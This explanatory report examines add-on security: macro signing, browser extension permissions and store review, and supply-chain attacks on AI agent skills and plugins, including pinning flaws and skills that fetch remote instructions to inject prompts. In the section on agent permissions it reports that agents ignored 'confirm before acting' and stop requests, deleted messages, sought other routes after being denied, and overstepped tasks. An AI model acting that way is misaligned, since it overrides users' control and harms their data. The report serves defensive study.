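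A certificate connects a publisher's key to a name. Anyone can make a certificate in any name (Office has come with a tool for this), so computers normally accept only certificates from recognised certificate authorities. These companies check an applicant's identity before issuing a certificate, but not whether the applicant is honest. A criminal can register a real company and apply in its name.

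### Any valid signature, or only a trusted publisher

Suppose an attacker registers a company called Invoice Tools, gets a genuine certificate and signs a malicious macro. The signature correctly shows that Invoice Tools, a real company, signed the macro and that nobody has changed it since. An organisation that accepts any valid signature would let this macro run.

Office can instead keep a list of trusted publishers and run a signed macro automatically only if its publisher is on the list. Invoice Tools would not be on it, so the attacker would need to either obtain the private key of a publisher the victim already trusted or get the victim to add a new publisher. Bontchev's remark about virus writers who signed their macros is based on this rule.

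The list of trusted publishers was especially effective against viruses that copied themselves from one document to another. Such a virus changes the macros in each document it infects, so each one needs a new signature, and the victim's computer does not normally have the attacker's key to make one. Criminals who email every document themselves can sign them all in advance, but they still have to get onto each victim's list. Lists also differ between organisations, so a key stolen from a small accounting firm helps an attacker only against the firm's own staff and the clients who trust it.

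The same reasoning makes a widely trusted publisher's key very valuable. The makers of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, signed parts of it with keys from two Taiwanese hardware companies. A certificate authority can revoke a certificate after a theft, but only once somebody notices. Office also automatically re-signs a macro project when someone saves changes to it on a computer that holds the right key, so a virus on a macro developer's computer might get the developer's signature without stealing the key.

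Users can also add the wrong publisher to the list of trusted publishers. The tick box in Office 2000 extended a decision about one document to every macro the signer ever produced. Administrators can avoid this by managing the list themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's strictest guidance also includes preventing users from using the message bar to enable macros from untrusted signers.

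The Centre also wants organisations to check macros for malicious code before signing them. If an organisation does this, its signature is useful evidence of safety, because it shows that the macro is the same one a colleague examined. The strength of that evidence depends on how carefully the colleague examined the macro, since a signature is equally valid when an employee signs without checking.

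### What extension stores know about a publisher

Google signs the extensions in its store, and Mozilla does the same for Firefox. These signatures show that an extension came through the store and that nobody altered it on the way. They do not show who wrote it, so users depend on the store's information about the publisher's account to identify the author.

The Chrome Web Store charges developers a one-time fee of $5 and requires two-step verification for their accounts. The fee is a weak deterrent. Even if each of the 9,523 malicious extensions that Jagpal and colleagues identified had come from a new account, the fees would have totalled less than $48,000 over three years. Developers can also prove that they control a website, and Google gives an "Established Publisher" badge to those with a verified identity and a good record over time.

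A good record is harder to fake than a $5 payment, but an attacker who takes over the account gets the record too. When Cyberhaven's extension turned malicious, the update came from the company's own account and under its name, so anyone who checked the publisher would have found a real security company. A record of several years protects users from newcomers, but it also gives them a reason not to look closely at the next update, which makes them more vulnerable if someone else takes control of the account.

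As a partial remedy, Google now lets developers register a public key with the store, which then accepts only updates signed with the matching private key. With this protection in place, an attacker who had access to Cyberhaven's publishing account but not the private key could not have released an update. The protection is optional, and it depends on where the developer keeps the key. Trust Wallet's attacker used a leaked upload credential, and a signing key stored in the same place might have leaked with it. The protection also doesn't help when a developer sells an extension, because the seller can hand over the key too.

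### TrojanPony

TrojanPony, the campaign of fake "improved" skills, used a genuine signature. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn identifies the signed program in the skills as a renamed copy of the real updater for Notepad++, a popular text editor. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder. That file weakened the computer's antivirus protection and installed a trojan.

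The updater's signature correctly showed that the program was unchanged and that the Notepad++ project had signed it. Renaming the program did not affect the signature, which covers a program's contents. But the signature did not cover the malicious file next to the updater or show who had put the two together. Nobody at Notepad++ had approved the skill, so a user or security program that trusted the whole package because of the signature would have been wrong.

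Attackers have used other companies' signed programs in the same way. Sophos examined a website that imitated Anthropic's and offered a product called "Claude-Pro Relay". The product's installer included what appears to be a signed updater for the antivirus software G DATA. VPNCentral's *Fake OpenClaw DeepSeek skill uses AI agent workflows to install Remcos RAT* describes a malicious skill that relied on a signed program from GoToMeeting, a video-calling service. Revoking the certificate would be a poor response because it would cause trouble for the honest company's customers, and the attacker could switch to another company's program.

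A signature on the whole skill would have been more useful because it would have covered every file, but it would only have identified the attacker's account as the source. The agent skills format doesn't require a signature, and without one, users have to judge a skill by its name, address and apparent popularity. According to ThreatRoundup, 50 bots had copied the campaign's fake Grand Theft Auto repository, which made it look more popular than it was.

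The attacker hijacked 20 repositories from a real developer, including learning-cmake, which had 3,300 stars. Checking the account would not have helped with these either, because a user could have correctly confirmed the owner's identity and still downloaded malware.

Zahn advises people to install skills only from the original author's repository and to look at the files first. This would have protected them from the fake copies, because the attacker did not alter the original skills, but people need to know who the original author is to follow the advice.

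### Version pinning

Version pinning is meant to stop a skill or plugin from changing after someone has approved it. Programmers usually keep plugins in Git, which saves each version of a project as a "commit" and identifies each commit by a 40-character hash. A marketplace can review one commit and record its hash in the catalogue. The agent should then install only that commit.

A pin therefore shows that code is unchanged but doesn't identify who wrote it. Pinning would have helped against the fake Paperclip skills, because anyone who had pinned the first version, which was harmless, would have kept it.

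Pinning is optional. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that a marketplace's catalogue can pin a plugin to a commit, but Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had no version pinning or content hash, so anyone who reinstalled would get whatever was in the repository at that moment. Red Hat was probably describing plugins that nobody had pinned. A single malicious change to an unpinned plugin reaches everyone who installs or updates it afterwards.

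### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, AIR Security's researchers reported that pins had been unreliable in four major coding agents. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code, and the agent would still report the pinned version as installed.

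This is like skipping the last step in checking a signature. The hash in the catalogue was correct and the marketplace's review may have been careful, but nobody compared the hash with the code that arrived. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix is one line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

Only someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit the flaw. But pinning is supposed to protect users when a repository's owner turns malicious, loses the account to a thief or sells the project. AIR says that repository takeovers had already affected 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. It calls Plugin4Shell "zero-click" because someone with a reviewed and pinned plugin could receive the malicious code without doing anything.

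AIR told all four vendors in June, and their responses differed.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix by 21 September, and Digital Matters found no sign of one on 27 September |
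| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix the program, because it was retiring it |

Digital Matters found that OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the new check, but Anthropic's release notes did not. By 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number. Many organisations use advisories and CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent, so some may have left the old versions in place. Meanwhile, GitHub's documentation described a pinned plugin as unaffected by later changes in its repository.

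A marketplace could not fully solve the problem, because the agent resolves the pin and installs the code. AIR notes that a marketplace could block one form of the attack by restricting where developers host plugins, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI. AIR has a commercial interest because it sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, but the vendors' fixes support its main finding.

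### What a pin leaves out

Even a working pin covers only the files in the package. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes an experiment in which a security company built a harmless-looking skill and got it into popular marketplaces. The skill directed the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill passed every check, the company changed the content at that address, which left the skill and its hash unchanged.

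This is a greater problem for skills than for ordinary code, because an agent can follow instructions in any text it fetches. A reviewer could reject skills that take instructions from outside addresses, but many useful skills have to consult websites, which exposes the agent to prompt injection. Money-radar worked in much the same way when it fetched a list of financial products from its publisher.

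Pinning a plugin to an old version also preserves that version's flaws. If the developer fixes a security hole, users who have pinned the plugin don't get the fix until someone reviews the new version and moves the pin. A marketplace with thousands of plugins would have to review new versions and move pins continually. Otherwise, pinning would protect its users from malicious updates but leave them exposed to known flaws.

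### Publisher checks in agent marketplaces

Agent marketplaces have begun to check publishers, mostly by confirming that they control an account or a name. In early 2026, ClawHub required only a GitHub account that was at least a week old. A patient attacker can easily meet this condition. The attacker behind the fake Paperclip skills waited six days before adding the malware.

The official MCP Registry, a public list of MCP servers that opened in preview in September 2025, requires publishers to log in to a GitHub account before using a name based on it, and to prove control of a web domain before using a name based on that domain. An impostor therefore cannot publish under a company's own domain, but can register a similar one. The registry holds descriptions of servers, while the programs are usually on npm, PyPI or a similar service. Users can also connect an agent to a server that is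 not in the registry, so the check protects only people whose software relies on the registry.

npm offers a form of signing that is relevant to MCP servers. A publisher can attach a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a package, but npm will install packages that have no such record. It would probably not have helped the users of postmark-mcp, the email tool that began copying messages to an outsider, because the same publisher released both the harmless and the malicious versions.

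Some agents now enforce checks themselves. Claude Code reserves certain marketplace names for Anthropic and lets administrators restrict which marketplaces employees can add. This restriction resembles Office's list of trusted publishers, except that it approves a whole catalogue at once. According to the release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, from August 2026, plugin installations now recheck the publisher, version or file they depend on. If one of these no longer matches, OpenClaw stops or asks again. This should catch a plugin that changes hands openly or a swapped file, but not a malicious update from a hijacked account if the user had agreed to accept that publisher's new versions.

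Elsewhere, a listing is weak evidence of who published a tool. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes an operation with about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. These appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues. Some catalogues mainly index GitHub repositories, so a fake can gain several listings without any catalogue operator confirming who made it.

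Verified names would help most against exact impersonation, where an attacker pretends to be a known company. They would help less against TrojanPony's copies, which claimed to be better than the originals. The label would have correctly named the attacker's account, and someone looking for an improved version would have expected a different author.

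## What declared permissions can and cannot prevent

Users who know an add-on's publisher still need some limit on what the add-on can do. Browsers set that limit with permissions. A permission combines a resource, such as the contents of web pages, with a scope, such as one recipe website or every website the user visits. An extension with the wider scope can also read the user's email and bank statements.

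### How a browser enforces a manifest

Developers list the permissions they want in the manifest. This one is for an imaginary extension that saves recipes:

```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage", "bookmarks"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://recipes.example/*"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "background.js" }
}
```

The "permissions" line names browser APIs (application programming interfaces), functions the browser offers to extensions. "storage" lets the extension keep its own data, and "bookmarks" lets it read and change the user's bookmarks. The "host_permissions" line lists the websites where the extension can work, and the asterisk stands for any page on the site. If the developer replaced the address with `<all_urls>`, the extension could work on every site.

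When someone installs an extension, the browser warns them about its more powerful permissions, which they must accept to continue. While the extension runs, the browser blocks its access to protected APIs and websites that are not in the manifest. Recipe Saver therefore can't read the user's browsing history, even if its code tries to. Content scripts can use very few APIs directly, so they have to pass most requests to the background script.

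Hsu and colleagues found two extensions with identical code, only one of which was malicious. The other's manifest lacked two permissions that the harmful code needed, so that code could not run. A small change to the manifest would have activated it.

If an update asks for additional permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user approves them. This protects users, but Heule, Rifkin and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser* that these requests irritate users and may lead them to remove the extension, so developers often ask at the start for permissions they might need later.

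### Honest extensions with flaws

Chrome's permission system was a response to mistakes by honest developers. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions. Firefox then gave every extension the user's full privileges, so a malicious website that exploited a bug in an extension could read and write any of the user's files and start other programs. But 88% of the extensions studied needed less than full privileges, and 76% used more powerful APIs than they needed.

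Barth and colleagues proposed giving each extension only the privileges it needed, dividing it into parts with different privileges, and isolating those parts. Google adopted this design for Chrome.

Carlini, Felt and Wagner then tested how well Chrome's extension security worked in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012). They reviewed the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 random ones, and built attacks to confirm the flaws they found. Forty of the 100 extensions had at least one flaw. In 27 of those 40, an attacker could take control of the extension's most privileged part and use all the extension's permissions. The table shows how much access the attacker would have gained.

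| Access an attacker could gain | Share of the 27 extensions |
|---|---|
| Pages on all websites | 44% |
| Private data such as browsing history, or pages on particular sensitive sites | 30% |
| Pages on sites without sensitive data, or ways to annoy the user | 11% |
| None | 15% |

Without a permission system, an attacker who took control of any of these 27 extensions would have gained every privilege the browser had. In more than half of them, permissions kept the attacker away from most of the user's web pages, though they did not prevent the flaws themselves. The extensions' developers asked for no more permissions than other developers did, so people who wrote insecure code could still write a reasonable manifest.

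Carlini and colleagues deliberately left out malicious extensions. They wrote that stopping them required "completely different tactics", such as warnings, security scans of the store and user ratings.

Declared permissions offer less protection against malicious developers, who write their own manifests. Recipe Saver's honest developer chooses its permissions before any attacker appears, so someone who exploits a bug in it gets only recipes and bookmarks. A malicious developer can request access to every website from the start and disguise the extension as something that would normally need it, such as a translation tool. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2012) demonstrated attacks by malicious extensions and concluded that Chrome's security model was "not a panacea".

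If an attacker takes over a legitimate extension, its manifest still provides some protection, because the attacker starts with the permissions that users have already approved and may have to ask for others. But the extensions with the most users tend to have the broadest access. In April 2015, Heule and colleagues found that over 71% of the 500 most popular Chrome extensions displayed a warning that they could "read and change all your data on the websites you visit". Among the top 50, it was 88%. The researchers did not check how many needed such broad access, but anyone who installed popular extensions would have become used to accepting it.

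### Why broad permissions are a poor sign of malware

Jagpal and colleagues found that 93% of malicious extensions asked for access to every site. This sounds like a useful warning sign, but 57% of other extensions asked for it too. Suppose that 9.5% of all extensions are malicious, roughly the rate in their study. Among 1,000 extensions, we would then expect these numbers:

| | Requests every site | Does not | Total |
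|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| Not malicious | 516 | 389 | 905 |
| Total | 604 | 396 | 1,000 |

Only 88 of the 604 extensions that make the request are malicious, so the request raises the probability of malware from 9.5% to about 15%. The same calculation with Bayes' rule is:

(0.095 × 0.93) ÷ (0.095 × 0.93 + 0.905 × 0.57) ≈ 0.146

A store that rejected all 604 would stop most of the malware, but it would also reject 516 harmless extensions, more than half of those submitted. An extension that doesn't make the request looks much safer, since only 7 of 396 (under 2%) are malicious, though that would change if attackers learned to ask for less.

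Hsu and colleagues suggest that some attackers may have listed many individual sites to avoid the in-depth review that Google gives to extensions with the broadest access. They examined the permissions of extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. Access to every site was the most common website permission among benign extensions, but malicious extensions more often listed Google's own sites, such as Gmail and the search pages for different countries. A quarter of the malicious extensions listed at least 198 addresses. Duplicates probably exaggerate the pattern, because one set of 1,130 extensions removed for malware or policy violations all had long lists of Google sites.

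API permissions were even less useful for telling malicious extensions from benign ones, because both groups mostly used the same ones. The main exception was permission to see the user's most visited sites, which was the second most common API permission among malicious extensions but not in the top ten for benign ones. Many malicious extensions needed this permission to replace the browser's new-tab page.

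Malicious extensions requested a median of four API permissions, compared with one for benign extensions. A reviewer could use the number of permissions to decide which extensions to examine first, but a high number is not enough reason to reject an extension, because some legitimate ones, such as password managers, need a lot of access.

### What Manifest V3 changed

Manifest V3 is the current version of Chrome's extension platform. It restricts what extensions can do even when users have approved their permissions.

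Under Manifest V2, an extension could pass review and later download new code from its developer's server. V3 bans this "remotely hosted code" and requires developers to include all code in the package they submit. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) explains that V3 also blocks functions such as `eval`, which run text as code. Otherwise, a developer could download the code as text and run it. Microsoft has the same ban for its Edge browser, so that it can check all of an extension's code before publication. The ban targets extensions like those in the ShadyPanda campaign, which downloaded and ran new code every hour.

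An extension can still download data. A developer could hide harmful code in the package and have the server send a harmless-looking setting that activates it. Reviewers could at least inspect the code, but they would need to recognise its purpose.

V3 also changed how extensions filter network traffic. When someone opens a news site, the browser sends separate requests for the article, its pictures, the advertisements and the trackers. V2's Web Request API let an ad blocker examine each request as it happened and cancel it. With its V3 replacement, Declarative Net Request, the ad blocker gives the browser rules in advance, such as "block everything from ads.example", and the browser applies them, so the ad blocker doesn't have to see the requests.

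V3 also replaces the background script, which could run continuously in V2, with a service worker that the browser can stop when it is idle. Users can decide whether to give an extension access to a site when they visit it, instead of accepting access to every site at installation.

### The dispute over ad blockers

Google said that Manifest V3 would improve privacy, security and performance. Critics suspected that Google also wanted to weaken ad blockers, since the new rules restricted them and Google makes money from advertising. In June 2019 Google responded on the Chromium Blog that this was "absolutely not the goal".

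Developers of ad blockers objected that fixed rules would make it harder to respond to new kinds of advertising. They also disliked the caps on the number of rules. According to *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), V3 allowed 30,000 predefined rules per extension and 330,000 for all extensions in a browser, so several ad blockers might compete for the same allowance. Developers also worried that advertisements would appear briefly while a service worker was starting. They rejected the performance argument because their products did not noticeably slow the browser, a position earlier research had supported.

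The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, questioned whether Manifest V3 would improve security at all. EFF (2019) noted that V3 stopped extensions from blocking requests through the old API but still let them observe requests and read web pages through content scripts. EFF (2021) added that Google had trackers on 75% of the top million websites, which gave it an interest in limiting tools that block them. EFF also quoted a Firefox manager who said that malicious add-ons were mostly meant to collect data and could still do so without the blocking part of the API.

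EFF's argument is strong against the filtering change, because an extension that steals browsing histories only needs to observe web requests, not block them. It is weaker against Manifest V3 as a whole, because it does not address the benefit of making all of an extension's code reviewable. Google could have banned remote code without changing how ad blockers worked.

Some evidence also supports Google's view that ad blockers could manage with fewer rules. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on EasyList, a widely used list of advertisements and trackers to block, which found that about 90% of its rules for blocking resources went unused in typical browsing.

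The developers' worst fears did not come true. *Privacy vs. Profit* compared the V2 and V3 versions of four popular ad blockers on 114 websites in ten rounds of tests. Overall, the V3 versions blocked ads and trackers about as well as the V2 versions, and one of them, Stands, blocked about six more trackers per site. But developers had spent years adapting their products, and Google had raised the rule limits and made other changes after they complained, so the result doesn't show that the original proposal would have been harmless, or that ad blockers will adapt as easily to future kinds of advertising.

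Firefox's version of V3 preserved more of what ad blockers could do, as Pantelaios and Kapravelos note in *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (2024). *Agentic AI* observes that users who want to avoid Chrome's limits now have to switch browsers.

### Did Manifest V3 reduce malware?

Pantelaios and Kapravelos tested 517 known malicious extensions written for V2. They converted each one to V3 automatically, ran it in a browser and checked whether it still tried to contact an address known to be malicious. Only 154 (29.8%) did. After the researchers adapted the extensions further, 290 (56%) worked. V3 did not completely eliminate any of the six categories of malicious behaviour in the sample.

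The first result makes V3 look more effective than it is, because converting an extension can break it whether or not it is malicious. A criminal who was making money from the extension would repair it, as an honest developer would. The second result is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it may still be too low, since the researchers did not rewrite each extension individually.

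The paper also reports that V3 removed 87.8% of the APIs linked to malicious or vulnerable code. In its detailed results, however, 87.8% is the share of malicious extensions that used `eval`, a function that V3 restricts. Many of the attackers who used `eval` could do without it.

Seetharam and colleagues later examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions released in the Chrome Web Store between January and mid-September 2025, more than three years after Google had stopped accepting new V2 extensions. They found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, or 2.8% of the sample. Some attackers had used V3's new features to redirect users' traffic.

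These studies show that malware can survive under V3, but not whether it became less common. To find that out, researchers would need to compare similar extensions from before and after the change and account for improvements in Google's review process. The ban on remote code probably made some attacks harder to hide, but there is no good estimate of how many it prevented.

### Permissions for agent tools

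The agent skills format does not require an author to declare which files, accounts or websites a skill will use. Even if the author writes that a skill "only reads your calendar", this is just a promise unless a program outside the language model enforces it.

Users' own instructions have the same weakness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

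Several coding agents enforce limits on what they can do. According to Yan, Claude Code users can set rules that allow, block or require approval for actions, including rules for commands, folders, websites and MCP servers. Claude Code also has a sandbox, and companies can set policies for all their staff. OpenAI's Codex has approval settings, fixed policies and a sandbox that the operating system enforces. But in OpenClaw, a skill can use all of the agent's authority over the computer unless the user has set up a sandbox.

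These controls mostly apply to the agent as a whole, so a new skill shares whatever access the agent already has. A browser can give Recipe Saver less access than an ad blocker because it runs them separately and tracks which one makes each request. An agent reads the instructions of several skills as text and acts on all of them. If a recipe skill and a banking skill are both active, the program that enforces the rules may be unable to identify which one led the agent to open a bank statement.

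MCP servers are easier to separate because the agent has to send each request to a particular server, so a rule can block one server's tools and allow another's. But the rule controls only the agent's requests, and a local server without its own sandbox can still do other things on the computer. When someone used postmark-mcp to send an email, an approval prompt could have shown the right recipient and text while the server secretly sent a copy to the attacker.

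Researchers have started to build permission systems closer to a browser extension's manifest. Yan mentions AgentBound, which applies manifest-style permissions to MCP servers, and SkillScope, which works out what privileges a skill needs for a particular task.

Yan also tried to classify MCP tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete something, so that people without technical knowledge could set rules for them. A language model read each tool's name, description and list of inputs. When Yan simulated rules that banned one type of action, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. The test used only ordinary descriptions. A malicious publisher could write a misleading one, so Yan concluded that the system was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

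### What users approve

When a rule doesn't settle whether an agent may do something, the agent usually asks the user. The amount of information in these prompts varies. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Actions and the default version of the agent Manus could ask users to allow an action without giving any context. Coding agents typically show the command they would run, though the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a whole plan.

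Showing the user a command before it runs is only useful if they can tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step. Anyone who approves it agrees to run all the code in `setup.py`, which the prompt does not show.

Agents also ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Some users chose automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests.

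Users can approve actions automatically and still supervise an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble. Watching could work for a long programming task, but a malicious skill may need only a second to copy a password.

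Yan tested approval prompts in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, every action needed the user's approval. In a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

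| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| User approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| AI model approved some actions | 10.0 | 46% |
| User set rules in advance | 10.9 | 60% |

People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and when the agent asked about unrequested actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Fatigue alone cannot explain this, because they saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve each action. Setting the rules may have made them feel safer, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later and did not assign them at random.

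The 40% figure should also be read with caution. It includes an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. Without that call, the rate falls to 32%. Participants also had no real money or data at stake. Still, 12 of the 34 people in the first group let the agent read private messages it did not need, and they had only 18 decisions to make, far fewer than someone who uses an agent all day would face.

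Platform vendors have tried to reduce permission prompts. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside its sandbox cut prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, and Codex and GitHub Copilot use the same approach. With fewer prompts, users might read each one more carefully. But if the sandbox is set up incorrectly, harmful actions will go ahead without a prompt.

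Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a model reviews actions for the user. Users can also turn off Claude Code's checks entirely, according to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026).

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for other ways to complete a task after a user denies permission. Some participants also saw agents stay inside the allowed folders but do more than they were asked. A permission can define where an agent may work, but it cannot determine whether a particular action there is part of the task.

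### A calendar skill that could steal email

Suppose that a skill arranges meetings and its author asks for three permissions:

| Permission | Reason |
|---|---|
| Read email | People suggest meeting times by email |
| Read and change the calendar | The skill has to find a free time and add the meeting |
| Connect to the internet | The skill creates video-call links and looks up public holidays |

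Each request is reasonable, and a reviewer who considered them one at a time would probably approve all three. But a malicious version of the skill could search the user's email for a confidential contract and send it to the attacker's server. It would need only the permissions to read email and connect to the internet, both of which the user has granted. Neither permission alone would allow the theft, because the skill has to both read the contract and send it.

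A sandbox on the user's computer might not help. The skill has to reach the user's online email account, so the sandbox must allow that connection. If the sandbox also allows connections to any website, the skill can send the contract to one.

Heule and colleagues proposed a solution to the equivalent problem in browsers. They argued that an extension can safely read sensitive data if it cannot send that data anywhere it shouldn't. For example, an extension that displays the number of unread messages in Gmail could still count them, but once it had read data from Gmail, the browser would stop it from contacting unrelated sites. If the user wanted to share something with another service, they would use a browser menu that the extension could not operate by itself.

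An agent could treat the calendar skill similarly, looking up holidays before opening any email and then allowing connections only to the calendar and video-call services. The skill could then not connect to the attacker's server. But it also has to invite people to meetings, so it could put the text of the contract in an invitation to the attacker, which the calendar service would deliver like any other.

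The agent could ask the user to approve each invitation to someone outside the company, showing the address and full text. This would be more useful than asking the user to approve a command, because most people can recognise a stranger's address or a contract in the wrong place. It would still fail if the user had stopped reading the prompts.

The restrictions would also have to cover everything the agent does after it reads the email. If they applied only to the skill's own scripts, the skill could include instructions for the agent to send the contract with a different tool. Searching outgoing messages for copied text would not be enough, because a language model can summarise the contract in new words. The safest approach is to treat anything the agent writes after reading private email as private, but then an agent that checked someone's email in the morning could not freely search the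 web for them in the afternoon. Running the calendar skill in a separate session would avoid this problem, as long as that session could not pass what it had read to the rest of the agent.

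## Review and removal in browser extension stores

An extension can do serious harm with permissions its users knowingly granted, so someone also has to check how it uses those permissions. Few users could do this themselves. Browser stores do it for them through store review, the checks a marketplace makes on an add-on before or after publication.

Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024) describes the controls in the Chrome Web Store:

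- **Review before publication.** Machine-learning systems look for suspicious behaviour and possible violations of the store's rules. An employee then looks at the extension's images, description and public policies. Depending on the results, Google may examine the code in more depth.
- **Repeated scans.** Google periodically compares what published extensions do with what their listings promise. It also pays outside researchers who report threats.
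- **Takedown.** Google removes a harmful extension from the store, so nobody else can install it there.
- **Remote removal.** If the risk is severe, Google also disables the extension in every browser that has it.

Review before publication can prevent harm altogether, but an extension may behave well during the review and change later. Repeated scans are meant to catch this. In *You've Changed*, Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos looked for such changes among 922,684 extension versions from six years. Their system first searched for extensions with unusual user ratings, then located the code that had made a harmless extension malicious. Comparing versions saves work because a reviewer who trusts the old version has to read only the new code.

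Taking an extension down from the store does nothing for people who have already installed it. Removing it remotely from their browsers protects them from further harm, but can't recover passwords or browsing histories that the extension has already sent to an attacker.

### Why Chrome's store had to be the only source

A store can review only the extensions that developers submit to it. In 2013, attackers were installing many malicious extensions in Chrome on Windows from outside the store. Chrome was supposed to ask the user before another program added an extension, but Kay (2013) explains in *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* that attackers were bypassing this prompt. These silent installs were a leading cause of complaints from Windows users, and Google found the damage hard to limit because it did not host the extensions.

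From 27 May 2014, Google therefore allowed Chrome on Windows to accept only extensions from the store. Chrome could disable extensions from elsewhere, and users could not turn them back on until the developer had put them in the store. *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Kay, 2014) lists some exceptions, including developers testing their own work and companies installing extensions on their employees' computers. Developers could still offer an extension on their own websites, or hide it from the store's public listings, as long as Google hosted it.

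The rule gave Google a copy of almost every extension that ordinary Windows users could install. Google could scan each one before publication and again later, link it to a developer's account, and stop distributing it. No company has ever been able to do all this with Office macros.

Attackers soon exploited the rule's exception for Chrome's "developer channel", an early version of the browser for people who want to test new features. Leichtling (2015), in *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions*, reports that malware was switching people to this version so it could install extensions from outside the store. Google extended the rule to every version of Chrome on Windows in May 2015 and planned to do the same on Macs from July.

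By then, requests for help uninstalling unwanted extensions had fallen by 75%. This is good evidence that the rule worked against extensions that people noticed, such as those that filled pages with advertisements. It is weaker evidence that the rule worked against spying, because someone who doesn't know an extension is recording their browsing has no reason to ask for help. The rule also made the store more attractive to attackers, who now had to get past Google's review to reach most Windows users.

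### How WebEval worked

Google's main tool for this review was WebEval, which Jagpal and colleagues described in their 2015 study. It processed an extension in five steps:

1. **Static analysis.** WebEval searched the extension's code and manifest for signs such as deliberately obscured code and similarities to known malware.
2. **Simulated browsing.** It ran the extension in a test browser that imitated a person's activity on the web, and recorded what the extension did. This matters because a malicious extension may do nothing until the user visits a particular kind of site.
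3. **Publisher signals.** It considered what Google knew about the developer's account. An extension that looks harmless deserves more suspicion if the same person has published malware before.
4. **Classification.** A classifier, a program that learns from past examples to sort new ones, combined these signals and decided whether the extension was probably malicious.
5. **Human decision.** An expert checked the result and decided whether Google should remove the extension.

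Google examined 99,818 extensions in the study, of which 9,523 were malicious. WebEval's detection rate of 96.5% was its recall, the share of malicious extensions that it flagged. Its precision, the share of flagged extensions that were malicious, was 81% in the last year of the study, so about one in five flagged extensions was a false alarm. Google needed the fifth step to avoid removing many honest developers' extensions from the store.

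The experts spent 464 hours on 10,120 cases, or just under three minutes each. At that speed, they would have needed about 4,600 hours to check all 99,818 extensions. WebEval made human review feasible by selecting which extensions they checked. Three minutes is enough to confirm an obvious case, but probably not to understand a large extension whose author has hidden its purpose.

Google caught half of the malicious extensions within minutes but took three months to catch 90%. The remaining 10%, more than 900 extensions, lasted longer.

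The 96.5% recall figure counts only malware that has been found, so true recall may have been lower. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an extension called TeleApp, which its developer last updated in December 2013, during the WebEval study, but which Google did not remove for malware until June 2022. TeleApp may have become harmful without an update, for example because someone took over a website it relied on, or Google may have changed its definition of malware. Otherwise, WebEval and every later scan missed it for more than eight years.

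### Minutes or months

TeleApp was an extreme case, but malicious extensions commonly stayed in the store for a long time. Hsu and colleagues studied 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. They call this a lower bound on how long the malware was available, because an extension could have been malicious before its last update.

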